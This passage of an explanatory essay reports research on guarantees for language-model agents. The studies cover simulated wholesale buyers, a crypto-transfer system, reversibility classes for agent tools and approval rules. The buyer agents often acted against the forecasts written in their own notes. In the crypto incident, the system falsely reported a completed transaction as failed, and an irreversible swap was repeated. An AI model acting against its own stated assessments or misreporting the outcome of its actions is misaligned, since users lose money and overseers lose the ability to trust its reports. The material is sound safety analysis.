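A proof about a threshold rule protects the company only if the agent follows the rule. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested 16 models as buyers for simulated fruit and vegetable wholesalers. Each run lasted 90 days, and the agents could keep notes from day to day. Many mistakes had delayed effects. A restaurant that received less than it had ordered, for example, could reduce its orders over the following weeks. The table shows the average profit per run for some of the models and for three programs that don't use a language model.

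| Buyer | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Planner with perfect foresight | \$16,923 |
| Program based on expert practice | \$10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | \$7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | \$7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | \$6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −\$8,667 |

The other 12 models also did worse than the fixed rule, which orders enough to cover recent demand plus a small reserve.

The best model's profit is 46% of the planner's, but this figure isn't a competitive ratio, because it is an average rather than a worst case and because profit has no natural zero.

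The agents' notes help explain the results. In a detailed study of nine models, agents wrote down a numerical demand forecast in 136 cases and stocked less than 60% of it in 107 of them. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been sold out for seven days in a row, then let it run out on nine of the next ten days. In 323 runs, customers reacted to short deliveries. Agents connected the reaction to the short deliveries in writing in 69 of those runs, and they also protected all their customers within three days in only 12 of the 69.

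These agents often wrote a better policy in their notes than the one they followed. When Bansal and colleagues replayed some runs with the orders the notes called for, the result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. The evidence comes from one kind of simulated business, and the researchers chose delayed effects large enough to matter. Still, the finding is a good reason to put a threshold rule in an ordinary program instead of in a model's instructions.

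A program can also carry out a decision wrongly. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes an incident in a working system that lets AI agents move cryptocurrency. The system reported that a transaction had failed when it had gone through, and a retry then repeated a swap of 200 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. Nobody can reverse such transactions. A similar fault in the migration example would make the company pay for two migrations, raising its cost on day 30 from 59,000 to 89,000 and the ratio from 1.97 to almost 3.

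Yin responds by proving a different type of guarantee. The system shows the user the exact transaction it proposes, then either carries it out exactly once or does nothing. This holds even if the model misunderstands the request, messages arrive twice or the outcome of an earlier attempt is unclear. Yin explicitly doesn't guarantee that the transaction is what the user wanted, so a person or a separate check on the agent's permissions still has to compare the proposed transaction with the user's intent.

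This is a worst-case guarantee without a comparator or a ratio. It supplies the last entry in the migration table, and competitive analysis can then address when to act. The proof covers the listed faults for any of the underlying models tested, but how much the safeguards improve results depends heavily on the model. In 60 adversarial tests, they raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points with two of the models but by only about 3 with a more cautious one.

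### Could reversibility classes supply the costs?

The theory of switching costs requires a cost for every move, including moves back. Two recent papers sort agents' actions by how fully they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes: actions that leave the world unchanged, actions that are exactly reversible, *compensable* actions, which a further action can make up for at some cost, and irreversible actions. It applies these classes to cases where users change their minds while an agent is working. The cost of a revision is the cost of compensating for earlier actions plus the work the agent has to discard.

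Their algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly undone, then returns to the point just before it. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3, an older model, on simulated tasks such as planning an event. In one run, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue just after the agent had sent out a proposal. They compared this agent with one that knew about the change from the start.

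| Response to the change | Quality (1 to 5) | Discarded steps | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77 |
| Went back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 137 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 117 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110 |

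Going back to the first conflict discarded far fewer steps than starting again, with about the same quality. However, it saved only about 9% of the total steps and used 17% more tokens, including those used to check for conflicts and judge the results. The test also favoured this approach because the change always came right after the first action that couldn't be exactly undone, so there was usually only one step to undo. Zhai and colleagues simulated the tools, so their experiment doesn't measure the resources compensation would take in practice.

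Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes and apply them to 536 tools that AI agents can use.

| Class | What undoing the action requires | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it, before any outsider has seen the change | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a "bounded, knowable cost" | 18 |
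| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | 115 |

So 154 of the 203 tools that change anything are in the last two classes, where the cost of undoing an action has no limit. A metrical task system requires finite distances, and nobody could specify them for an agent that uses those tools freely.

The labels are also uncertain. One author reviewed 148 of them with the help of AI and agreed with 75. In most of the other cases, the reviewer chose a more cautious label. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable, but the reviewer put only two tools in that class. The two papers sometimes disagree too. Zhai and colleagues treat an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat a message to outsiders as irreversible because the recipients may already have read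 it.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show why a single label for each tool is not enough. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed an agent's mistake, but it also erased any changes a colleague had made since. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added later. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a more complex editor. The cost of undoing an action therefore depends on what has happened since, including what other people have done, whereas the distances in a metrical task system are fixed.

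The classes could supply switching costs for a small set of compensable actions with fixed fees, such as bookings the agent can cancel for a known charge. If there are only two states, it wouldn't matter if one direction cost more than the other, since every round trip includes both moves. But the agent would need the actual fee, not just an upper limit, because overestimating it weakens the guarantee, as it did for the firm with two depots.

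A more immediate use of the classes is to decide when an agent should ask for permission. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule of asking before any action that changes something. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. The entire improvement came from treating a request for a web page as a possible way of leaking data. The classes assume that a tool works as intended, so they wouldn't cover a fault like the one that caused the duplicate swap.

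### Agents without a fixed list of actions

Trying to write a guarantee is useful even when the attempt fails. In the migration example, the agent's policy looked equally sensible before and after each change, but the best ratio rose from 1.97 to 2.45, to 30, or to no finite number, depending on the change. A company that works through the table before deployment would learn, without knowing how the agent's language model works, that it should ask the supplier how long the offer will last and pay for a backup. It could also check the guarantee afterwards by comparing the agent's bill with what the planner would have paid.

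The objection is that most of the table can't be filled in for an agent with an open-ended job. An agent that runs an online shop can write new programs, contact strangers and sign up for services, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Its costs include damage to the shop's reputation, which has no agreed price, and customers and competitors will react to what it does. The best possible result may also be impossible to define, because it depends on products and offers that nobody has thought of. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a tool that the system doesn't recognize counts as irreversible unless a trusted description shows otherwise. This precaution is sensible, but it means that every new tool without such a description adds a possibly irreversible action.

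The objection is strongest against a single guarantee for everything an agent does. The same shop may still make many recurring decisions with known prices, such as when to switch from hourly to yearly server rental. An ordinary program can make those decisions under a competitive rule while the language model handles the rest. The shop can then state a limit for its server bill, as long as the model can't override the program or change the demand the program sees. If the model can do either, the limit must also cover the model's behaviour, and the missing entries in the table matter again.
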